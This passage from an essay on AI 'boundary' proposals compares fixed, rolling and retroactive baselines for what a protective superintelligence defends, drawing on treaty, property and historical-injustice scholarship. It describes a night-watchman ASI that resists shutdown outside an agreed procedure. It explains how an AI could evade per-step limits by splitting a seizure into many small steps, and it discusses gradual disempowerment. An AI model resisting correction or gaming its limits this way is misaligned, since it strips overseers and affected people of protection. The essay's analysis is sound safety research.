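With a fixed baseline, the parties can map the protected boundaries before the AI starts, and anyone with a copy of the map can later compare the AI's conduct with it. An inaction baseline would require anyone checking the AI's conduct to check a prediction of what would have happened if the AI had never acted. A rolling baseline would require a continuously updated record of who holds what, and the AI might be the only party able to produce one.

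International law offers a precedent. In a 1986 case between Burkina Faso and Mali, the International Court of Justice described a general principle that new states keep the borders they had at independence. The principle is meant to prevent wars over frontiers after a colonial power withdraws, and it doesn't require proof that the borders were fair.

It also ranks legal title above actual possession, and a fixed baseline has to choose between the two as well. The year-10 map of the valley recorded possession, so it gave Ben the two plots he had seized. If Ben had not changed the land register and it still named Ana as their owner, a map of titles from the same day would give Ana five plots, Ben four and Cleo one. That would undo the first seizure without an earlier baseline date.

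### A treaty between rivals

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman considers a world in which the United States and China are racing towards ASI and war is possible. He assumes that engineers have largely solved alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The night watchman could then be the centrepiece of a treaty that ends the race.

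Besides stopping invasions, the ASI would prevent genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, block extortion between states, and stop governments from using AI to make authoritarian rule permanent. It would also protect its own position by preventing or auditing the training of rival ASIs and resisting anyone who tried to shut it down or change its aims outside an agreed procedure. Neyman wants it to keep improving itself so that it can allow other countries to build more powerful AI over time.

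To win the powers' trust, he proposes that they first agree on a document that sets out the night watchman's duties. They would then get enough access to the development process to confirm that the AI was trained on that document and has no hidden loyalty to one side. He does not mention a dated map, but one would suit the first step well, because each government could read the map before signing.

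Neyman would prefer the night watchman to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but he says that agreeing on such a map may require an exception there, which he calls sad but perhaps necessary. He compares the bargaining to the drafting of the US Constitution, when the states compromised over the slave trade and representation because almost any union was better for them than none.

One reader asked what the night watchman should do if the Chinese government sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. A map can only resolve that question if it shows whether Taiwan belongs to China. A fixed baseline therefore forces the powers to settle their worst border disputes before deployment, or to record them as unsettled. Another reader doubted that any major power would give up invasion as a last resort. Neyman also considers a version with two night watchmen, one American and one Chinese, but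 recognises that they could disagree over Taiwan too.

He would allow the powers to amend the night watchman's duties, or retire it, only by consensus. He thinks the amendment rule should not name the United States or China, since they may not be important in a hundred years. Naming them would be like having an old treaty that still gave the Vatican great power today, a comparison he credits to Rose Hadshar. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a different aim, makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council, on the grounds that no agreement can work without them. The council can admit others later.

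Neyman's reason for not naming today's powers in an amendment rule also applies to a fixed map. A list of protected borders names today's states and could preserve them long after the people living there wanted something else.

One reader suggested present property rights without war as the fallback on Earth if negotiations fail. States now bargain knowing that war is the last resort. If the night watchman rules out war, what each party keeps without a deal strongly affects every deal it makes. Present holdings are an obvious candidate for the fallback because everyone already knows roughly what they are. But the reader warned that a power might reject any fallback that left it worse off than it expected to be without the night watchman.

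*On Owning Galaxies* objects that property rights are only entries in government databases, upheld by violence and power, and are unlikely to survive ASI. This is less damaging to a fixed baseline than it sounds, because the night watchman would supply the power, and outsiders can copy and check a database entry. The objection is much stronger if the AI does not follow its instructions. A reply to *On Owning Galaxies* similarly argues that misaligned AI would leave nobody with anything, but that an AI that follows its developer's specification as intended might well preserve property.

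### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Rivals may accept a rule more readily while they are unsure which of them it will restrain. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply this to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress. They argue that a guaranteed 80% of very large gains is much better than an 80% chance of all of them and a 20% chance of nothing, but a state that has already won does not have this reason to share.

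Moorhouse works through the argument in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a large enough lead to dominate the other. Each has an even chance of winning, and the winner will control 10,000 units while the loser will control 1.

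Moorhouse assumes that both states care about orders of magnitude, so a rise from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. The value of a holding is then its logarithm:

value of the gamble = ½ · log₁₀(10,000) + ½ · log₁₀(1) = 2

A guaranteed 100 units also has a value of 2, so each state should accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units in place of the gamble. An even split would give each of them 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

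The gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives the smallest guaranteed amount it would accept. At even odds, that minimum is 100 units each, which leaves 9,800. The gain shrinks as the odds become more uneven.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Gain from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Suppose two states have even odds of winning today, but next year one of them will have a 90% chance, and nobody yet knows which. Waiting a year would reduce the gain from 98% to 60%, whichever state pulls ahead. Moorhouse proves more generally that the expected gain never rises with time if today's odds are the best estimate of tomorrow's. A state that is ahead may still want to wait for better terms, but the weaker state can offer it a larger share for signing now.

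These figures support an early deal, but they only partly support a fixed baseline, which protects what the two states hold today without dividing what they may acquire later. If a rule held each state to its present 10 units for good, both would prefer the gamble, which is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units. Suppose instead that the night watchman guarantees those 10 units and lets the winner take the rest. The loser ends up with 10 units instead of 1, and the winner with 9,990. On Moorhouse's assumptions, this is worth as much to each state as a guaranteed 316 units, which is more than the unprotected gamble but far below 5,000. To get most of the gain, the rivals would also have to agree on how to divide resources that nobody holds yet.

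They are also uncertain only about the future. In year 10, Ana may not know whether she or Ben will be stronger later, but she knows she has lost two plots.

### Whether such a deal would hold

Moorhouse's first worry is enforcement. A state that could take almost everything by breaking the agreement has little reason to fear sanctions or a damaged reputation. He suggests that the two sides could grow in step, watch each other and retaliate against small breaches. He compares this to the treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, which relied on satellites and on-site inspections, but warns that the decisive technology might be easy to develop in secret. The two sides could also build a joint military force run by AI systems bound to uphold the terms. Such a force would be close to a night watchman, and it would need an agreed record of what to uphold. Moorhouse is more hopeful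 than not that some combination of these methods would work.

The behaviour of each state's own AI also matters. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that AI systems willing to break the law make it harder for leading nations to commit in advance to sharing the benefits of AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AGI might instead help countries make binding commitments, but that these could serve coercion as well as cooperation. For example, a state could bind itself to carry out a threat.

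Moorhouse's other main worry is that people will sign before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. To limit such mistakes, Moorhouse suggests testing whether the parties understand a deal, capping the share of future resources they can stake, and letting a later tribunal cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. A fixed baseline reduces this problem because people keep what they already have instead of trading away something they have never seen. However, a state could still sign a map without realising how valuable a strip of seabed would become.

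*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* is Moorhouse's summary of his argument. One reader argued that such deals do not have to be made early, because some kinds of agents might work out afterwards what they would have agreed to under uncertainty, and honour it. The reader accepted that nobody can be sure the first powerful agents will be like that, which leaves a reason to write the agreement down beforehand.

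### Whether people have already arranged the world

Research on learning human preferences offers a different reason to protect the world as it stood at deployment. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that robots usually begin work in places where people have already been acting. They assume that people have arranged these places to suit themselves, so the state of a place is evidence of what people want.

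Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, uses a single observation: the state *s*₀ at the moment someone switches the robot on. It assumes that a person called Alice has been acting there for a certain number of steps, usually choosing what serves her goals best. For each possible set of goals θ, it adds up the probability of every past that could have led to *s*₀:

*p*(*s*₀ | θ) = the sum of *p*(past | θ) over all pasts that end in *s*₀

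The method then searches for the goals that make the observed state most likely, and the robot pursues a weighted mixture of these goals and its assigned task.

Shah and colleagues simulated a room with a fragile vase in the middle and gave a robot a reward that covered only reaching a purple door. A robot that followed this reward alone walked through the vase, while one using the new method went around it. The second robot inferred that Alice cared about the vase, because she had been moving about the room and would probably have broken it otherwise. When the researchers put the vase far from any route Alice would have taken, and told the robot where she had started, the robot broke it, because the vase's survival was no longer evidence of her wishes.

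The method needed a complete model of a tiny world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) used a simulator to extend it to larger environments. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the same idea with a robot that sees an untrodden carpet and can infer that people have been avoiding it on purpose.

If people have already arranged their surroundings as they like when an AI system is deployed, a fixed baseline has more in its favour than convenience. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, use this assumption to explain why people often want a robot to do nothing by default, because most changes would then be for the worse. They also recognise that the assumption can fail for one person. If Alice's room is messy, their method will not infer that she wants it clean, even though she may have asked the robot to tidy up.

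With two people, it can fail more seriously. Another of their examples is a basket of apples beside a tree. Apples do not get into baskets by themselves, so a robot can infer that Alice wants to harvest them. But the basket would look the same if she had stolen the apples from a neighbour, and the robot would then have correctly inferred only what the thief wanted.

The same is true of the valley in year 10. Ben holds plots 5 and 6 because he wanted them and could take them. If the AI treated the valley as the work of one person, it would conclude that people wanted the plots to be his. If it considered Ana separately, it might infer from her failure to recover them that she did not much care. If it knew that Ben was too strong for her, it would learn nothing about her wishes from that failure, just as the robot learned nothing from the distant vase.

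Shah and colleagues suggest that later work could model an environment as the product of several people with different goals. Such a model might show that Ana and Ben both want the plots, but it would not settle who is entitled to them. The assumption therefore supports a fixed baseline for vases and carpets much better than for disputed land. The arguments from a stable reference and from early agreement do not depend on this assumption, and they can support a map that everyone knows is unjust.

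### Gifts and newcomers

A literal snapshot fails even if the boundaries at deployment are perfectly just. In the ten-plot example, a snapshot from year 10 leaves out Ben's later gift to Cleo, and an AI that defended the snapshot would wrongly interfere on behalf of Ben, who did not want its help.

States would face the same problem. Neyman expects that countries might choose to form a world government once the night watchman is in place, and he would let them, provided nobody is coerced. If the borders were protected exactly as they stood on deployment day, that merger would count as erasing all of them. His proposal must therefore allow the map to change, even if it starts as a snapshot.

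Newcomers are a harder problem. Suppose Dora is born in the valley in year 11. If the snapshot lists every protected boundary, it doesn't include her skin, because she had no body in year 10. Defenders can easily fix this by protecting everyone's body, whenever they are born, and applying the date only to holdings. But this doesn't give Dora any land, because all ten plots already have owners on the list. If Ana dies and leaves her a plot, a literal snapshot still protects it for Ana.

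A list of boundaries drawn up at deployment omits any company founded later and any state that later breaks away from another. One of Neyman's readers asked what the night watchman would do if a state began killing a regional ethnic group and the group tried to secede. The duties Neyman gives the night watchman cover the killing, but they don't settle whether the new border would deserve protection.

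Digital people, meaning AI systems with moral standing, would be another kind of newcomer. In Forethought's edition of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say societies may have to decide whether digital people should be able to own property and make contracts. They see a case for these rights, partly because such rights would give digital people an alternative to violence and deception. A list of holdings from before digital people existed would offer them nothing. But if every new digital person automatically received a share, whoever could copy themselves fastest would gain the most, a problem MacAskill and Moorhouse raise about votes.

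Defenders can reply that the map at deployment is a starting point that can be changed through an agreed procedure. The entry for plot 10 changes if Ben and Cleo register their gift, but the entry for plot 3 stays the same if Ben simply takes the plot. Unlike a rolling baseline, this approach never changes a boundary because of possession alone. It keeps the main advantage of a fixed baseline because the AI cannot amend the record by itself.

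Neyman's consensus rule is too slow for ordinary changes, since the great powers cannot vote on every land sale. The original document would need a transfer rule for these, with amendment kept for cases its drafters did not foresee. For ambiguous cases, Neyman suggests having a panel of people with AI assistance decide, or instructing the night watchman to work out what such a panel would decide. He also mentions a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength, although he thinks this would need a better definition. Under such a bargain, a state could improve its claim by becoming stronger, which is part of what the fixed date was meant to prevent.

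Scheduled reviews have a similar weakness. Moorhouse points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. The provision arguably made the treaty possible. But if one side has become much stronger by the time of a review, it can demand better terms, and both sides may race for advantage as the date approaches.

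A consensus rule avoids that by giving each major power a veto, which leaves newcomers dependent on the existing holders. Dora, a breakaway state or a community of digital people could ask for a place on the map but could not vote on it.

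## The case for protecting boundaries as they stand at each moment

A rolling baseline protects whatever boundaries exist at the time, so it covers Dora from the day she is born, unlike a map from year 10. The people who already hold land don't have to agree to this. Boundary proposals do not argue for a rolling baseline by name, so this case is also a reconstruction.

### Changes that need no amendment

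A rolling baseline handles most of the changes that make a fixed map outdated. Once Cleo is farming plot 10, the rule protects her there. If a family moves abroad, the rule protects them in their new home and the new tenants in the old one. A company founded last week has the same standing as one founded a century ago. If several states merge, the AI starts protecting the union's outer border and stops protecting the lines inside it. None of this requires an amendment that a great power could veto.

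The rule also doesn't require historical records. The AI has to know who holds what now, and outsiders may find it hard to check whether it is right, but nobody has to establish who held a field in 1950. The philosopher David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that a title to property that is clear today will seem doubtful in fifty years, even if someone can prove every fact behind it.

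Hume also explains why protecting present possession tends to keep the peace. He imagines people who have left their old societies and want to form a new one. They agree that possession should be stable but must still decide who gets what. Giving each thing to the person who could best use it would start endless quarrels, because people judge such claims in their own favour. The easiest solution is for everyone to keep what they have, which people readily accept because they grow attached to what they have long enjoyed and can easily do without things they never owned.

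This argument is stronger when the AI is very powerful. Under a retroactive baseline, an AI might evict the rightful owner of a field because it got the field's history wrong. Under a rolling baseline, it has no reason to evict anyone already settled there, so the same mistake would not lead to an eviction.

But Hume recommended the rule only for the founding of a society. If people kept applying it, he wrote, "restitution wou'd be excluded, and every injustice wou'd be authoriz'd and rewarded". Applied once, his rule is a fixed baseline set on the day of the agreement. It would become a rolling baseline only if people reapplied it every day, which he opposed.

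### Following today's law

A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* argues on more practical grounds that, where several boundaries are possible, designers could "simply build and deploy systems to match current legally protected boundaries". Deployment would be easier because nobody would have to change the law first or enforce only the parts of it that a theory of boundaries can derive. The commenter also lists questions that may have no objective answer, such as when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary and whether euthanasia always violates one. Legislatures answer such questions and revise their answers, and an AI built this way would follow the revisions.

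However, as with a fixed map, it matters whether the AI protects title or possession. In most legal systems, Ana still owns plot 3 the day after Ben seizes it, so an AI that followed the law would take her side. Courts and land registries establish her title by looking at the past, so the AI would still depend on their archives. A rolling baseline based on possession needs no archive, but it protects thieves.

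Anyone who can change the law can also move a baseline that follows it. A government that wanted Ana's land could pass a statute taking it from her, and the AI would then protect the new owner. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) predicts that AI agents will produce legal doctrine as well as be subject to it. An AI that helped draft statutes or decide cases would be helping to set its own limits, which a fixed baseline is meant to prevent.

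### The present, the previous step and a moving window

"As they stand at each moment" can refer to several comparisons, which treat a recent seizure differently.

An AI that compares possible outcomes with the present state can stop Ben before he takes plot 3, but has no reason to remove him afterwards.

An AI that compares the present state with the previous step can also correct a crossing that has just happened. Suppose each step lasts a day and Ben takes the plot on Monday night. On Tuesday the AI can see that Ana held it the day before, and it can remove him. If it misses that chance, by Wednesday the previous day's holder is Ben. (The stepwise inaction baseline uses a prediction instead of the recorded previous state.)

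The result depends on how long a step lasts, and the theory of boundaries does not yet provide a natural length. Davidad told Lakin that the current formalism uses a single global clock with discrete ticks, which he called clearly inadequate. He would rather order events by which ones can cause which others.

A moving window compares the present with the state a set period ago. With a five-year window, the AI in year 15 would protect the holdings of year 10, just as the fixed baseline does. In year 17 it would accept Ben's gift to Cleo, and in year 19 it would accept his seizure of plot 3. The window gives Ana five years to recover her plot, but the AI also treats Cleo as an intruder on her own plot for five years.

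Hume describes a more selective window, which lawyers call prescription. Present possession outweighs an earlier claim only if it has been long and uninterrupted. An AI following this rule would have to track each holder's history of possession as well as the date.

A rolling baseline removes the need to amend a map, but if it is based on possession, a gift counts only once it is complete. When Cleo first walks onto plot 10, Ben still holds it, and her arrival looks much like Ben's arrival on plot 3. The AI has to know that Ben agreed. Davidad gives the example of a surgeon who cuts into a patient to remove a tumour. Unless the patient has some way to register consent, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon from cutting.

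### Halfway through an invasion

The main weakness of a rolling baseline is that it protects the results of successful violations. Davidad suggests that a night watchman defend boundaries "including those of aggressors". Before a war, this limits punishment, because the AI stops the attack but does not invade the attacker in return. The suggestion is harder to apply once the attack has partly succeeded.

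Suppose an invader has taken 40 of a country's 100 districts before the AI can act. If the invader's boundaries are its pre-war borders, the AI can force its army back to them without violating them. If its boundaries are the current ones, they include the 40 districts. The AI must then stop the invader from taking more districts and the defenders from retaking the 40, so in effect it imposes and maintains a ceasefire along the front line. Davidad didn't specify a date in his remark, and he may well have meant only the pre-war borders.

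The front line may also be unclear. Hume defines possession as having a thing in one's power to use, and says this power comes in degrees. A wild boar caught in a snare is ours if it cannot possibly escape, but he finds no sharp line between an impossible escape and an improbable one. An AI would have the same difficulty deciding who possesses a town where both armies are fighting. Arriving a day later could permanently change which side it protects there.

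A defender of the rolling baseline could reply that the night watchman is supposed to stop invasions before they start. If it never failed, no seizure after deployment would succeed, and the baseline would absorb only peaceful changes. This reply is fair if the protector is nearly perfect, but a rule also has to cover the protector's failures. Under a rolling baseline, the AI has no reason to reverse seizures it failed to stop. Under a fixed baseline, it could still restore the 40 districts the following year.

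### How small losses add up

An invasion is easy to notice, but smaller crossings are harder to deal with. No boundary is fully sealed, so a practical rule has to ignore some of them. The same commenter on davidad's dialogue wonders how much of a toxin one person may feed another before it counts as a violation, and whether the carbon dioxide in ordinary breath is acceptable. Under a rolling baseline, the crossings the rule ignores can add up.

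Suppose Ana has a farm of 100 acres, and the AI tolerates any movement of the fence that shrinks her farm by no more than 1% at a time. After *n* movements of exactly 1%, she has

100 × 0.99ⁿ acres

She has 50.5 acres left after 68 steps and just under 50 after 69, so by permitting every step, the AI has allowed half the farm to be lost.

Now suppose the AI uses a fixed baseline and allows a total loss of 5%. After five steps Ana has about 95.1 acres. A sixth would leave her with about 94.1, so the AI refuses it.

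Lowering the limit on each step only delays the loss.

| Largest loss allowed per step | Steps until at least half is gone |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 |

A computer system could change an account or a database 6,932 times in an afternoon, far more often than anyone could move a fence. At one change per second, half the holding would be gone in under two hours.

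A moving window also slows the loss without stopping it. If the fence can move each month to take 1% of the remaining farm, half the farm is gone after five years and nine months. If the AI also refuses any step that would leave the farm more than 5% smaller than it was twelve months earlier, the fence can move only five times a year, and half the farm is gone during the fourteenth year.

### An AI that chooses the size of its steps

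Property law has long treated gradual and sudden changes differently. Hume reports that, under the civil law, soil that a river deposits imperceptibly belongs to the owner of the bank it joins. If the river suddenly tears off a large piece of land and carries it to the opposite bank, the owner there does not acquire it until it has joined his land and the trees have put down roots on both sides. Because a river doesn't plan, letting its slow changes move a boundary is fairly safe.

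If a rule forbids taking half a farm at once but allows 69 small steps with the same result, an AI that searches for the best permitted plan has reason to choose the small steps. This is true whenever more land would help with its task, even if it has no wish to harm Ana.

Replacing the limit with a penalty may not remove this incentive. Suppose the AI is going to take 50 acres, and the penalty for each step is the square of the number of acres lost since the previous step. Taking all the land at once incurs a penalty of 50², or 2,500 points. Taking one acre at a time incurs a total penalty of 50 × 1², or 50 points. Dividing the loss into *k* equal steps divides the total penalty by *k*, so the AI can make the penalty arbitrarily small by taking smaller steps.

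If the penalty is proportional to the loss, the total penalty is 50 points however the AI divides the land, so it gains nothing by splitting. But such a penalty also applies to every trivial crossing. If the designer adds a threshold so that the AI can ignore these, the incentive to split returns.

Several systems can also jointly cross a boundary. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that existing laws were generally not designed for the small decisions of billions of AI agents, and that actions that are harmless when people take them may cause harm at the speed and scale of AI. If a thousand agents each take a strip of Ana's land too narrow to count as a violation, the limit has to apply to her total loss, whoever causes it, because a limit on each agent's conduct won't protect her.

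### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control of their societies without any single event that counts as a violation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to run them, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces human labour and thought. A state that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to represent them. AI also gives states more influence over culture, which can make it harder for citizens to organise and resist. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of control could become permanent even if each AI system does what its designers intended. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the claim, saying that people can keep nominal authority while losing real influence, with "no single misaligned act required".

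*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient, they may displace people working alone even if their work reflects human values less well. Economically and culturally important work would then drift away from what people value. Each step could be an ordinary hiring decision or purchase, and a rolling baseline would allow them all.

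The most detailed reply, Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argues that the most convincing versions of the story either require misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding most of the power. People would lose their wages, but some would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. Even if AIs earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax any surplus. Heads of state and of AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and would have strong reasons to cooperate to prevent disempowerment. Davidson guesses that, if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He adds that people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerged, when they would understand it better.

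Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for the other side. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies spread across rival blocs. People who hand more decisions to AI get ahead, then adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Companies stop offering AI that tells users unwelcome truths about where this is leading. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though he still considers it unlikely on such a scale.

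Kulveit replied that owning capital helps people only while a state enforces their property rights. He also doubted that formal power would continue to bring real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, for example, but the king has almost no say in how it is spent. Another reader objected that British kings did not lose their power smoothly. Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown, and later kings gave up power knowing what had happened to others.

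The tax example also shows a limit of the fixed baseline. The king still formally owns almost everything he did before, so a baseline that recorded only holdings would miss his loss, and it would miss the same kind of loss among ordinary people. To detect gradual disempowerment, the designers would have to record people's actual influence at deployment, perhaps by listing which decisions they could still reverse. Influence is much harder to measure than land.

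Consent creates a further difficulty. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over their domains afterwards. Others might then have to make similar deals to keep up. If the AI's rule lets people give away what they hold, a fixed baseline would permit these deals too.

### Whether people would notice

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. They leave out protest, political conflict and people's ability to organise. Drawing on a history of military technology, he compares an invention to an open door that people can choose not to walk through. He also argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major upheaval before such AI arrives. If he is right, public resistance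 might prevent some of the losses that a rolling baseline would permit.

But people have to notice a loss before they can resist it. In a 1995 essay, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and to measure later changes against them. By the time the next generation started work, the stocks had shrunk, and the smaller stocks became the new standard.

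Suppose a stock falls by 1% a year and each scientist works for 30 years. Each sees a decline of about 26%, but over three consecutive careers the stock falls by about 60%. Even if every measurement is accurate, the scientists can underestimate the total loss because each one measures from a new starting point.

A rolling baseline would make the same pattern part of an AI's rule. The scientists compared the stocks with those of 30 years earlier, while an AI that looks only at the previous step uses a much more recent baseline. It might keep excellent historical records, but the rule would give it no reason to use them. This weakens Davidson's argument that people can respond to gradual changes as they emerge, because some of those changes may seem normal by the time they become serious.

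### A limit on total change

An obvious repair is to keep the rolling baseline and add a limit on cumulative change. The limit could stop the fence at the sixth step, but the AI would need a starting point for the total. If it counts from the day of deployment, then at any later time

present holding + net loss since deployment = holding at deployment

If Ana has 95.1 acres and the counter shows a loss of 4.9, adding the two gives the original 100, so the AI does not need to store the original figure separately. For the size of Ana's farm, the repaired rule is a fixed baseline with a 5% tolerance.

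Counting only recent changes avoids a permanent reference, but this is the moving window under which half the farm could be lost in the fourteenth year. Another option is to measure each person's loss from the most they have ever held. In the valley, counting from year 10, that is three plots for Ana, six for Ben and two for Cleo. These add up to eleven plots, one more than the valley has, because the plot Ben gave Cleo counts towards both their totals.

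A better version counts only losses that the holder did not agree to. If Ana sells ten of her 100 acres, her reference falls to 90, but if a neighbour gradually moves a fence onto her land, her reference stays at 100. New people and institutions can get references when they first acquire something. This version is the same as the fixed map with a transfer rule, since each holding's reference changes only by consent and the AI needs a record of every sale and gift.

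## The case for protecting boundaries as they stood at an earlier date

Under a fixed map with a transfer rule, losses count only from the day the AI starts work. Ben took plots 5 and 6 from Ana five years before that day, so she would never get them back under that map. A retroactive baseline starts earlier, so the plots can count as hers. Boundary proposals contain no argument for one, so this case is again reconstructed, mostly from philosophical work on historical injustice.

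### A date set by engineers

The deployment date depends on when engineers finish testing and when the hardware arrives, which have no bearing on who is entitled to a piece of land. Suppose an army seizes a province in March. An AI that starts work in February stops the invasion. But if testing overruns and the AI starts in April, a fixed baseline defined by possession lists the province as the invader's, and the AI defends it against the people who lost it.

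The AI also makes the seizure more secure. Before year 10, Ben has to guard plots 5 and 6 himself, while Ana can look for allies or wait until he is too old to fight. An AI with a duty to defend would turn her away for as long as it ran, so a wrong that might have lasted a decade would become permanent. Ben has gained a guard he did not have before, even though a defender of the fixed baseline may describe this as leaving things as they are.

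States have made claims that a retroactive baseline would support. When Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania broke away from the Soviet Union in 1991, they said they were restoring sovereignty that the Soviet Union had unlawfully interrupted in 1940 and 1941. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2004) notes in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* that other states disagreed sharply about this argument. An AI that began work in 1985 with a fixed baseline based on possession would have listed all three countries as Soviet territory, whereas an AI using a 1939 baseline would have listed them as independent.

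### Nozick's principle of rectification

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), gave the best-known account of why past wrongs affect present holdings. He argues that a holding is just if someone first acquired it fairly and it then reached its present holder through free transfers, such as sales and gifts. When someone has violated either condition, his principle of rectification uses the history of the wrong and the best estimate of what would have happened otherwise to determine who should hold what now.

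If the starting position in the valley was fair and the two exchanges would have happened anyway, rectification reverses Ben's two seizures and leaves the exchanges alone. In year 15, Ana should have five plots (1, 2, 3, 5 and 6), Ben three (7, 8 and 9) and Cleo two (4 and 10). A retroactive baseline set at year 0 gives the same result if it has a transfer rule.

But Ana may have sold plot 4 to Cleo only because losing two plots had left her short of money. Rectification might then require Cleo, who paid a fair price and wronged nobody, to give the plot back. In *How Far Back Should We Go?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2002) argues that questions about what would have happened often have no factual answer. If European settlers had not stolen land from Native Americans, they might have traded peacefully, stayed at home or stolen something else, and no evidence can show which of these is the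 right comparison. Researchers who study AI side effects can define inaction as a no-op, but there is no agreed definition of inaction for a colonial settler.

Nozick recognised that the history needed to rectify past injustices would often be missing. He assumed that victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they otherwise would, and that the worst-off group is the most likely to include the victims of the gravest wrongs or their descendants. A rough rule of thumb might therefore be to organise society so that its worst-off group does as well as possible, though he added that this example may well be implausible. Davidad's night-watchman score also depends only on the worst-off citizen, so its resource term might partly rectify past injustices without needing a date.

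Nozick, the best-known modern defender of the night-watchman state, accepted that past injustices might be so great that a more extensive state was necessary in the short run to rectify them. An AI modelled on the night-watchman state might likewise need to spend a period correcting past boundary violations before it limited itself to protecting boundaries.

### Rights that shrink

In *Historical Rights and Fair Shares* (2012, first published in 1995), the philosopher A. John Simmons offers a limited defence of historical theories of property. One reason to take these theories seriously is that they capture much of what people ordinarily believe. If a thief takes Ana's bicycle, most people think she is entitled to that bicycle, even if she still has as many bicycles as her neighbours.

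Simmons accepts that a just holding can become too large. If castaways have divided an island fairly and more people wash ashore, the first arrivals may have to give up land so that everyone can have a fair share. Luoma and Moore (2024), in *Rectifying Historical Territorial Injustices*, find two readings of what this means for stolen territory. On the first reading, the newcomers' urgent needs override the original group's rights, but those rights survive in full. On the second, the group loses its rights to some of the land but keeps rights to land somewhere within its old territory.

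Suppose newcomers reach the valley after year 15 and a fair share falls to two plots. On the second reading, Ana's claim shrinks from five plots to two. She still holds plots 1 and 2, so Ben may no longer owe her any land, although he would have to give four of his six plots to the newcomers. If he had driven her out of the valley, he would owe her two of the plots she used to hold and could not offer her plots 7 and 8 instead.

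Luoma and Moore object that this may put the burden on the wrong people. If newcomers have nowhere else to go, it seems unfair that only the group whose land they happened to enter must make room for them. They prefer a theory that bases territorial rights on a group's occupation of a place and its wish to govern itself.

### When circumstances change

Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that a change in circumstances can make an unjust holding just. His example is a plain where each group has its own waterhole and there is enough water for all. Group F invades group G's waterhole and forces G to share it. Later, every other waterhole in the east of the plain dries up. Even if F had never invaded, G would now have to let F drink. F is therefore entitled to share the water it had been taking wrongly, and Waldron says the drought has superseded the injustice.

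The wrong itself can help create the new circumstances. If F had stayed at home, its members might have been able to walk to water further west. The journey from G's waterhole is so long that many of F's small children would die on the way. The children have done nothing wrong, so G has to share with them.

Waldron first applied the argument to countries that Europeans had settled, including New Zealand. The British Crown bought most of the South Island, 34 million acres, from the Ngai Tahu tribe for just over £14,750, about a tenth of a penny per acre, and left the tribe 35,000 acres. An official tribunal later found that the Crown had acted unconscionably. But the country's population has grown about twentyfold since 1840, and millions of non-Maori New Zealanders have nowhere else they could reasonably be expected to go. Waldron finds it unbelievable that justice there now requires anything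 like what it required when Europeans first arrived. A retroactive baseline of 1840 would ignore these changes because it compares only who holds the land now with who held it then.

Waldron's argument gives Ben much less support, because it depends on changed circumstances rather than the passage of time, and nothing happened between year 5 and year 10 to make Ben need Ana's plots. Waldron also holds that people should do everything possible to immediately reverse an injustice that has just taken place. His view therefore supports a retroactive baseline for a province seized the month before deployment. In 2004, he thought that Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, which he considered unjust, differed from the New Zealand case because the settlers could return to Israel, less than a day's walk away.

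A wrongdoer may still owe something after an injustice has been superseded. Caleb Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, separates returning what was taken from reparation for the wrong of taking it. Changed circumstances can defeat the claim to its return, but the claim to reparation survives. In the drought, G can't send F away, but F still owes G something for the invasion. Waldron also treats compensation for the original wrong as a separate question.

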